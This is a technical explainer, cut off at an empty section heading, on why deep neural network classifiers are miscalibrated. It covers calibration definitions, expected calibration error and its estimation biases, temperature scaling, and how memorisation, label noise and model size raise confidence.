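# Why deep classifiers are miscalibrated: memorisation, class imbalance, distribution shift and architecture

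## What calibration is and how it is measured

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which have many layers of adjustable numbers (parameters) that training fits to labelled examples. Such a network outputs a probability for every class, and people act on these probabilities. For example, a clinic may pass a scan to a doctor whenever the predicted diagnosis has a low probability, which helps only if low-probability predictions are often wrong. Calibration is this agreement between probability and outcome. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80 of every 100 predictions with probability 0.8 are right. The classifier is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

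*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared several learning methods and found that neural networks predicted well-calibrated probabilities, while boosted trees and naive Bayes distorted theirs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that newer networks were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of a 1998 design had an average probability close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average probability was well above its accuracy. The two papers are not directly comparable, because the 2005 result concerned problems with only two classes. Still, many researchers concluded that networks had traded calibration for accuracy. That view has looked less secure since *Revisiting the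 Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found several recent kinds of image classifier to be both accurate and well calibrated.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

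$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, for instance, become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.66, is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing, but doubling them would raise the confidence.

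Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood. For one example, this is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42, if the first class is the true one, and about 2.3 if the third is. A probability near zero for the true class gives a large loss, and the loss reaches zero only at a probability of one.

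### Definitions of calibration

With more than two classes it is less obvious which probabilities have to match which frequencies. The most demanding definition concerns the full probability vector. Take all inputs for which a network outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Forty per cent of them should belong to the first class, 30% to the second and 30% to the third, and the same should hold for every other vector the network outputs. If $f(X)$ is the vector for input $X$ and $Y$ is the true class, the condition is

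$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every vector } p \text{ and every class } k.$$

Class-wise calibration, sometimes called marginal calibration, considers each class separately. Among all inputs to which the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.3, 30% should be foxes, whatever probabilities it gives the other classes.

Top-label calibration concerns the confidence alone. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Then

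$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every confidence } p.$$

Top-label calibration is much weaker. For the vector (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), as *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) points out, it guarantees only that predictions with a confidence of 40% are right 40% of the time. The other 60% of the inputs could all belong to the second class, and the network would still be top-label calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else from a long list. The patient has good reason to care whether the 10% is right, but top-label calibration doesn't require it to be.

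The top-label definition also pools the predicted classes. Suppose a network predicts "cat" and "dog" equally often, always with confidence 0.8, and is right on 90% of the cats and 70% of the dogs it predicts. Pooled, it is right 80% of the time, so it passes, although both numbers are wrong for anyone who knows which animal the network predicted. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) argues for requiring the match separately for each predicted class. (Confusingly, it reserves the name "top-label calibration" for this stricter version and calls the pooled one "confidence calibration".)

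Most of the literature uses the pooled top-label definition, mainly because researchers can estimate it. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes calibration errors for the full probability vector as notoriously hard to estimate. With 100 classes, almost no two inputs receive the same vector, so there is no group of inputs in which to count frequencies. In experiments on deep classifiers, "calibration" without a qualifier normally means pooled top-label calibration.

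### Calibration without accuracy

A classifier can meet all of these definitions without being able to tell the classes apart. Kumar and colleagues give the standard example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set where half show cats and half show dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated, even for the full vector, but it cannot tell a cat from a dog. The same is true of any model that always outputs the base rate, the share of cases that belong to each class. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.01 is calibrated, and its constant prediction of "healthy" is right 99% of the time, but it cannot help identify which patients have the disease.

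The reverse case is a network that classifies 99 images out of 100 correctly but has a confidence of 0.90 on each. It separates the classes very well but is miscalibrated by nine percentage points. A classification problem typically has infinitely many calibrated models, as *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes, ranging from the useless constant model to the one that outputs the true probabilities. A low calibration error alone therefore does not show that a classifier is good, and any comparison of two classifiers' calibration should also report their accuracies.

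### Expected calibration error

The definition of top-label calibration refers to all predictions with exactly the same confidence, and in a finite test set there may be only one prediction with confidence 0.9137. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, often 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Within bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, one computes the share of correct predictions, acc($b$), and the mean confidence, conf($b$). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference, with each bin weighted by its size:

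$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into two bins. The first has 600 predictions with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.85, and the second has 400 with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.75. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, does show this, and is positive for an overconfident classifier. In the example, the mean confidence is 0.85 and the overall accuracy is 0.81, so the signed gap is +0.04. This is half the ECE because the underconfidence of the 400 predictions partly cancels the overconfidence of the 600. If the 400 had an accuracy of 0.85, the signed gap would be zero and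 the ECE would be 0.12. The signed gap can never exceed the ECE in size, but it can be far smaller. Any argument about the causes of miscalibration therefore needs both measures, since a high ECE alone is not evidence of overconfidence.

A reliability diagram shows the same information bin by bin. It plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, so a calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it and an underconfident one above it. The example would give a point below the diagonal at confidence 0.95 and another above it at 0.70. Guo and colleagues caution that these diagrams do not show how many predictions each bin holds. A large gap from the diagonal at confidence 0.3 may involve only a dozen images out of ten thousand, so papers often print a histogram of confidences alongside the diagram.

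### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced to recalibrate trained networks, adjusts a network's confidence with a single number. It divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the earlier example become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.50. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence and one below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows, the class probabilities approach equality. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. One chooses $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on labelled data held out from training.

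Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible corrections added little or no improvement. When Guo and colleagues gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which amounts to temperature scaling. Most of the miscalibration in their networks was therefore overconfidence shared across classes.

Minderer and colleagues also use the fitted temperature to tell whether a network was overconfident or underconfident before scaling. A best temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, and one below 1 indicates underconfidence. They also compare networks after temperature scaling, because a general excess or lack of confidence can hide other differences in calibration. Temperature scaling cannot correct overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others at the same time. In the example with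 1,000 predictions, a temperature high enough to lower the 0.95 confidence to 0.85 would also push the 0.70 confidence further below its accuracy of 0.75.

### How far to trust a measured ECE

Binning makes ECE computable and also makes it wrong, in two opposite ways.

Calibration errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin has 100 predictions at confidence 0.82, of which 92% are right, and 100 at confidence 0.98, of which 88% are right. Both confidence levels are off by ten percentage points, yet the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so it contributes nothing to ECE. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited test data, the binned error can never exceed the true error, and they construct cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested a recalibrated 16-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of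 photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

Sampling noise, by contrast, increases ECE. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 100 predictions at confidence 0.80 will rarely get exactly 80 right. The typical deviation is about three percentage points, and because the formula takes absolute values, deviations above and below do not cancel across bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this with simulated predictions from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed the distribution of a real network's. With 200 predictions and 15 bins, ECE was systematically large. In a further simulation, they found that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 test examples, and that with fewer than 500, only miscalibration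 above 10% can be detected reliably.

More bins mean less cancellation and more noise. That would be a mere nuisance if the noise affected all classifiers equally, but Minderer and colleagues show that it depends on accuracy. They work with squared differences, for which the algebra is simple. If a bin holds $n_b$ predictions, the expected value of its measured squared gap is

$$(\text{true gap})^2 + \frac{1}{n_b}\,\mathrm{Var}(C - A),$$

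where $C$ is the confidence of a prediction and $A$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a narrow bin $C$ hardly varies, so the variance is close to $a(1-a)$, with $a$ the accuracy in the bin. This is largest at an accuracy of one half and shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches one. Less accurate classifiers, as long as they are right more than half the time, receive the larger upward bias.

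A simplified example illustrates this consequence for two classifiers tested on the same 10,000 images, divided into equal-sized bins. Each classifier's accuracy and true gap are constant across its bins. The last two columns give the square root of the expected squared gap.

| Classifier | Accuracy | True gap | Measured with 10 bins | Measured with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
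| B | 70% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The more accurate classifier is in fact worse calibrated, and it looks so with 10 bins, but with 100 bins it looks better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues observed such a reversal in real networks. They applied temperature scaling to ImageNet classifiers of one design that differed in size and amount of training. ECE was then almost linear in classification error, but whether it rose or fell with error depended on the number of bins. Anyone claiming that accuracy harms or helps calibration has to rule out this artefact first.

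There are partial remedies. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions, because equal-width bins put most of a confident network's predictions in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. They also propose using the largest number of bins at which accuracy still rises steadily with confidence. Minderer and colleagues plot calibration error against classification error instead of ranking networks by ECE alone, and check the result against measures that need no bins.

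With 10,000 test images in 15 bins, noise can raise the ECE of a perfectly calibrated network to roughly 1.5% at most. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, far more than noise could produce, but the 1.26% that remained after temperature scaling might be mostly noise. A difference of half a percentage point between two networks on a test set of this size is weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

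### Calibration error, refinement error and the puzzle

Cross-entropy can describe miscalibration without bins because it is a proper loss, meaning that no forecast has a lower average loss than the true probability. Suppose a two-class model predicts the same probabilities for a group of inputs, 85% of which belong to the first class. If the model gives that class a probability of 0.85, its average cross-entropy is 0.423, the lowest possible value. The average rises to 0.493 at a probability of 0.95 and to 0.699 at 0.99.

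The loss of 0.493 at a probability of 0.95 has two parts. Replacing 0.95 with 0.85 would reduce the loss by 0.070, which is the calibration error. The remaining 0.423 is the refinement error, the uncertainty left because the model gives the same output to inputs from different classes. The same split holds for every proper loss and any number of classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes refinement error as the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration of the model's outputs, and calibration error as the loss that this recalibration removes. Temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged and can only reduce calibration error. The model that outputs 0.5 for every cat and dog has no calibration error, but its refinement error is ln 2, about 0.693, the maximum for two equally common classes.

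Propriety also makes the miscalibration of neural networks puzzling. Training minimises cross-entropy, and the expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the network outputs the true probabilities, which are calibrated. A network would therefore be calibrated if it had unlimited training data from the same distribution as the data it is used on, was flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and was trained to the minimum loss. Miscalibration means that at least one of these conditions fails. Training sets are always finite, so the network with the lowest training loss need not have the lowest expected loss.

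A wrong model does not necessarily cause miscalibration, since the constant model in the cats and dogs example is badly wrong but still calibrated. A network can also scale its own logits through the weights of its last layer, so it could have learned during training anything that temperature scaling achieves. If a temperature above 1 lowers the loss on held-out data from the same source, then pure cross-entropy training with unlimited data would have made that improvement too. The first explanation to consider for the uniform overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured is therefore the finite training set and what a large network does with it.

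## How memorising the training set raises confidence

A network memorises a training label when it fits a label that it would not have predicted from the rest of the data. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog". A network trained on all the other photographs would answer "cat". If it answers "dog" when this photograph is included in training, it has memorised the label. A network may also need to memorise correct labels on atypical pictures, which can help with rare cases.

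An over-parameterised network has enough parameters to memorise the whole training set, but it may not do so, for instance because training stops early. Memorisation differs from overfitting in accuracy, where error on new data rises as training error falls. A memorising network's test error often keeps falling, so anyone who tracks only accuracy will miss what happens to its confidence.

The argument from memorisation to overconfidence has four premises:

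1. The network can fit every training label.
2. Once it has done so, cross-entropy still falls as the logits grow.
3. The larger logits carry over to new inputs.
4. The network gets some of those new inputs wrong.

If all four hold, confidence on new inputs approaches one while accuracy stays below one. Confidence cannot exceed one, so the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) cannot exceed the test error rate. A network with a test error of 27% can be overconfident by at most 27 percentage points, and one with a test error of 1% by at most one point.

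### Fitting every label

Large image classifiers can fit their training sets, at least when these hold tens of thousands of images. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, trained a 50-layer network on three image datasets and averaged the largest and second-largest logits separately over the training images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second-largest 0.4. A difference of 14.2 gives the second-ranked class less than a millionth of the predicted class's probability. The differences were 13.2 on CIFAR-100 and 15.7 on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

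The network would make the same correct predictions on the training images if the logits differed by only 0.1. Training adds the extra 14 units because a wider gap lowers the loss.

### Why the logits keep growing

With two classes, an example's margin, $m$, is the logit of its true class minus the other logit. The prediction is right when $m$ is positive, and the cross-entropy of the example is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, every margin is positive, so doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss. Doubling them again lowers the losses further, so no finite weights minimise the training loss.

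Data that some linear classifier can fit perfectly are called linearly separable. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the weights on such data under gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After $t$ steps the weight vector is

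$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore settles, and their length (norm) grows without limit. The direction it settles on is the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For a linear classifier, the direction alone decides which class it predicts, and the length decides only how confident it is.

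The margin $m$ grows logarithmically because of the shape of the loss. When $m$ is large, the loss and the size of its slope are both close to $e^{-m}$, so each step increases the margin by an amount proportional to $e^{-m}$. The margin therefore keeps growing, but only as $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Each further unit of margin multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7, and the training loss falls roughly as $1/t$.

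A small example shows how this affects new data. Let every training example have the same margin $m$. On the test set the classifier gets 90% right, also with margin $m$, and 10% wrong, with margin $-m$. Its test loss is

$$0.9\,\ln(1 + e^{-m}) + 0.1\,\ln(1 + e^{m}).$$

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 90% |
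| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 90% |

The test loss is lowest at $m = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, where the confidence is exactly 0.9 and matches the accuracy. Beyond that point the training loss keeps falling and the test loss rises. For large $m$, each further unit of margin adds about 0.1 to the test loss, because it adds about one unit to the loss on the tenth of test examples that are misclassified. Since the margin grows as $\ln t$, so does the test loss. Soudry and colleagues prove more generally that the loss on held-out data grows at least logarithmically if the direction to which the weights converge misclassifies even one held-out example.

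Suppose the network in this example could not fit 5% of the training labels, and gave them the margin $-m$ instead of $m$. The training loss would then be lowest at $m = \ln 19$, where the confidence is 0.95. A few examples that the network keeps getting wrong are therefore enough to stop the logits from growing. Once the network memorises those examples, larger logits always reduce the training loss.

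The theorem concerns linear classifiers and applies exactly to deep networks only in special cases, for instance when training changes a single layer and the network's internal units have stopped switching on and off. Other optimisers can settle on a different direction, as Soudry and colleagues found for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. But the logits grow under much weaker assumptions. Cross-entropy reaches zero only if the difference between logits is infinite, so any method that drives the training loss towards zero must increase that difference. Modified losses such as focal loss can slow this growth, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits it.

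Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10 without any such penalty. They trained it for far more epochs (passes through the training set) than usual.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
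| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled even though the network made fewer mistakes. If the 8.9% of examples it still misclassified account for nearly all of the final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to giving the true class a probability of around two in a million. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and recommend watching the classification error instead. That advice is reasonable for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the model did get worse for anyone who uses its probabilities.

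### From training images to new ones

In a linear classifier, higher confidence carries over to new inputs automatically because the same weights multiply every input. The last layer of a deep network likewise applies the same weights to the features of every image, including new ones. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that much of the excess confidence comes from this layer. The researchers took a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, froze everything below the last layer, and retrained that layer for a few epochs while switching off a random part of its weights. Confidence moved closer to accuracy, and accuracy held up. The features were the same before and after, so the last layer must have contributed to the overconfidence. However, random masking itself limits confidence, so the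 frozen features may also have contributed.

A flexible network could in principle memorise the training set without being overconfident on new images, if its logits were extreme only in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image and moderate everywhere else. Chidambaram and Ge have to rule this out in their theory by assuming that the logit of a training image's label changes little in a small region around the image, and they report experiments that support this assumption.

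Memorisation raises confidence on new inputs only to the extent that the network extrapolates from the memorised points, and training can limit this extrapolation. Mixup, a form of data augmentation, trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the target 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The network can then no longer lower its loss by producing extreme logits for inputs between training images. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments on image datasets, the confidences of ordinarily trained networks clustered near one, while those of Mixup networks were more evenly spread.

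### Falling error and rising loss

Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence of loss and error in an ordinary training run of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the step size by a factor of ten, a common way to let training settle, and test error and test cross-entropy both dropped immediately. For the rest of the run, cross-entropy got worse while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They suggest that the network gained accuracy by sacrificing well-modelled probabilities, and that overfitting in large networks appears in the probabilities rather than the error rate. They say they cannot claim that the link between capacity and miscalibration is causal.

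Test loss includes both calibration error and refinement error, so it can rise without calibration getting worse. The network might have become worse at ranking its predictions by how likely they were to be right, even though more of them were right. Determining whether calibration worsened requires tracking the two errors separately.

Berta and colleagues separated calibration error from refinement error by fitting a new temperature to the validation data after every epoch and comparing the loss before and after scaling. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, calibration was best early in training, while refinement kept improving after the total loss had begun to rise. The epoch with the lowest total loss was therefore best for neither. This supports the interpretation that, in the curve Guo and colleagues recorded, the network was still learning to separate the classes better late in training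 and the loss rose because of its confidence. Berta and colleagues suggest choosing the epoch by the loss after temperature scaling and correcting the confidence afterwards. In their vision benchmarks, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by the raw validation loss and then scaling.

Their theory explains why the two minima have no reason to coincide. Suppose the inputs of each of two equally common classes follow a normal distribution, with the same spread and different means. The true probability of the first class is then a logistic function of $w^* \cdot x$ for some ideal weight vector $w^*$. Consider a linear model with weights $w$, and measure lengths and angles after rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$, define

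$$a = \|w^*\| \cos\theta .$$

Berta and colleagues call $a$ the model's expertise. It depends only on the direction of $w$, and it determines both the refinement error and the error rate, which is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The calibration error is zero only when $\|w\| = a$. For example, a model with an expertise of 2 gets 16% of cases wrong, and it is calibrated only if $\|w\| = 2$. If $\|w\| = 4$, its logits are twice as large as they should be, and dividing them by a temperature of 2 brings the calibration error to zero. Training changes the direction and length of $w$ together, and nothing in the procedure keeps the length equal to the expertise.

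They then study logistic regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples both grow in a fixed ratio. Weakening the penalty stands in for longer training. Calibration and refinement errors are again lowest at different values of $\lambda$, but the data determine which error reaches its minimum first. It is almost always calibration error when most features are about equally informative, as in the image experiments, and refinement error when there are a few good features among many poor ones. The theory therefore does not imply that longer training always trades calibration for refinement. The theory also does not require memorisation, since logistic regression can be overconfident on data that it cannot fit perfectly.

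### Wrong labels

Label noise is a cleaner test of memorisation, because a network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the training set contains every possible input once, each with one label drawn at random from the noisy labelling process. The network that minimises cross-entropy on this set assigns probability one to each input's recorded label. Its confidence is one everywhere, so its ECE equals its error rate.

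If every image has one clear class and 20% of the labels are wrong, the memorising network is right on 80% of inputs, judged by the true classes, and its signed gap is +0.20. A network trained on unlimited data from the same process, with many labels for each kind of image, would give "cat" a probability of 0.8 for cat pictures, because 80% of them are labelled "cat". Its predicted class would always be right, so its signed gap would be −0.20. The same label noise therefore makes the first network overconfident and the second underconfident, though both have an ECE of 0.20.

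Noise correction is meant to prevent this by adjusting the loss with the probabilities that each class gets mislabelled as each other class. Feng and colleagues used the exact probabilities, which nobody knows in practice. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked early, above that of uncorrected training, then fell to the same poor level as uncorrected training. When an input has only one label, the corrected loss can't average over several labels, so it is still minimised by giving a single class a probability of one. The correction affects only which class that is.

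Two further experiments fit this account. When Feng and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network, which leaves much less room for memorisation, correction markedly improved calibration at all noise levels. The corrected network's accuracy also rose steadily as they increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten. When an image has several conflicting labels, the network can no longer minimise the loss by confidently predicting one of them.

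The theorem describes a limiting case. Real test images are not in the training set, and a network that has memorised one mislabelled cat may still recognise the next cat correctly. An ECE equal to the error rate is best read as the worst outcome memorisation can produce, and long training pushes a network towards it.

### When a temperature cannot undo the damage

Temperature scaling cannot reverse the effect of memorisation on logits where classes overlap, that is, where the same kind of input sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to another. It would if memorisation only multiplied all logits by a common factor.

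Raising the temperature can lower a memorising network's confidence without recovering the correct probabilities. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes might be given a group of photographs that show wolves half the time and huskies the other half, so that the correct output is 0.5 for each. A memorising network instead follows the label of a nearby training image, and might give "wolf" a very large logit and the other 999 classes equal small ones. Raising the temperature then moves probability from "wolf" equally to all 999 alternatives. At the best temperature for this group, "wolf" has 0.5 and "husky" about 0.0005. The average cross-entropy is 4.15, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities and 6.91 for a uniform guess over the 1,000 classes. The group has top-label calibration, because "wolf" is right half the time at a confidence of 0.5, but the full probability vector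 is badly wrong. The same temperature also lowers confidence on photographs of classes that resemble no other, such as teapots, where a confidence near one was right.

Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version for networks that fit every training label and whose logits change little near the training points. If a fixed share of each class overlaps with a few others, the average cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, even when the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities. The excess for a uniform guess grows at the same rate. They also show that an idealised form of Mixup avoids this growth under further conditions on the data. Excess cross-entropy includes lost refinement as well as miscalibration, so the theorem does not by itself imply a high top-label ECE.

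Their experiments are harder to interpret. In one, they drew two classes from overlapping normal distributions in 300 dimensions and trained on 4,000 points. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.04 with little overlap, 0.40 with moderate overlap and 0.47 when the classes were almost indistinguishable. With ordinary Mixup and no scaling, it was 0.12, 0.15 and 0.19 respectively. Taken at face value, the temperature scaling results show that the method fails completely as overlap increases.

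But temperature scaling should not fail like this with only two classes. A very high temperature turns every output into 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, on any data, so a properly fitted temperature should give a loss close to that value or below it. The reported test loss after scaling was 4.30. On CIFAR-100 without added noise it was 5.50, while a uniform guess would score ln 100, or 4.61. The search for the temperature probably stopped far from the best value. These results still show how extreme a memorising network's confidence can be, and that Mixup restrains it. But they are weak evidence about the limits of temperature scaling, and the case for those limits rests on the theorem.

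### When fitting does little harm

A confidence near one is right on the training set of a network that has memorised it, because the network gets every one of those images right. On this view, memorisation makes a network overconfident because its training accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, turn this idea into a decomposition:

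$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|.$$

Their first empirical claim is that networks trained with cross-entropy have a training ECE close to zero, even early in training, when they still get many training images wrong. Their second is that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the generalisation gap, which is the difference between test and training error. If both hold, a network of any size is well calibrated when its generalisation gap is small. For example, a network with a training error of 20% and a test error of 21% should have a test ECE of at most about one percentage point.

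For a network that fits its whole training set, the second claim follows almost automatically. The training error is zero, so the generalisation gap equals the test error, and an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its test error. The claim adds information about networks that have not fitted all their training data, where this bound does not guarantee the result.

The main experiment used car and truck images from a synthetic dataset of several million pictures resembling CIFAR-10. Carrell and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them, on 10,000 of these images for 100 epochs. Early in training, its ECE was below 0.05, although it still misclassified more than 20% of test images. As it began to fit the training set, the confidence of its predictions rose to 0.9 and above. By the end, the training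 error was near zero and the test ECE was close to the test error. A second network was trained on new images in every epoch, about a million in all, so it could not memorise them. Its ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 across a wide range of test errors.

This comparison separates memorisation from capacity better than most, because the two networks did not differ in their number of parameters. It does not separate repetition from the amount of data, since the second network saw a hundred times as many different images. Carrell and colleagues found the same bound during training for several convolutional and non-convolutional architectures. They say that neither claim holds universally and that they do not yet know exactly when each one holds. *What You See is What You Get (2022)* gives a formal counterpart for two-class problems. If the joint distribution of a network's outputs and the labels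 is similar on training and test data, its binned calibration error is similar on both.

Training can give calibration even when a network is far from the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss on new data. They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models, which considers only adjustments that change similar outputs by similar amounts. For squared loss, the square of a smoothed calibration error is at most the reduction in loss that such an adjustment could achieve. If no such adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, this calibration error is at most 0.01, though the model may still be far from the best possible one.

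Minimising a proper loss does not always satisfy the condition, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression with one input, where the first class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The two classes are equally likely between −1 and 1, but the best logistic curve rises smoothly through this region. At inputs just below 1, it gives the second class a probability of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. Logistic regression cannot represent the step that would correct this. A deep network can usually represent such adjustments with a few additional layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect training to have already found any that would lower the loss. They offer this argument as a heuristic and do not prove it for real networks.

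In the worked example with 10% test errors, reducing the margin from 8 to ln 9 cuts the test loss from 0.80 to 0.33 but raises the training loss from 0.0003 to 0.105, so training on the same examples will never make this simple adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference between training and test loss to reconcile the older findings with the newer ones. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so their training loss no longer indicated their test loss. Many recent models train on so much data that the two losses nearly coincide, and an adjustment that lowers the test loss also lowers the training loss.

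## Model size, regularisation and the training loss

The designer of a network chooses its size, its loss and how strongly training penalises large weights. These choices affect how much of the training set the network can memorise and how far its logits grow once it has done so. Guo and colleagues varied four such choices one at a time, and the common view that large, lightly regularised networks are overconfident rests largely on their results. (Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.)

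### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

The depth experiment used residual networks, which are CNNs with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The networks all had 64 filters per layer and differed only in their number of layers. The width experiment kept the depth at 14 layers and changed the number of filters per layer. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, even where the larger networks made fewer mistakes. The smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated.

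Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training, which keeps their mean and spread steady and makes deep networks easier to train. It made a 6-layer CNN slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whether the training steps were small or large. Guo and colleagues found it difficult to pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the final predictions. A network that trains more easily may fit its training set sooner, leaving more epochs for its logits to grow, but the experiment didn't test this.

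The last experiment varied weight decay, the penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer residual network whose only other regularisation was data augmentation and batch normalisation. Accuracy was best at a moderate penalty. ECE kept falling well beyond that point, then rose slightly at the strongest penalties, which may have disrupted training. Tuning weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore give a penalty too weak for the best calibration. The trend at the time was towards less weight decay, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones.

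Guo and colleagues don't claim causality, although they varied each factor while holding the others fixed. Their experiments show that changing the depth changed the ECE in these set-ups, but not how it did so or whether it would under a different training procedure. The weight decay result is evidence against the idea that a large number of parameters alone makes a network overconfident, because the 110-layer network had the same number throughout. It fits better with the account in which size makes memorisation easy and weight decay limits the resulting growth of the logits.

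### Size and accuracy across many networks

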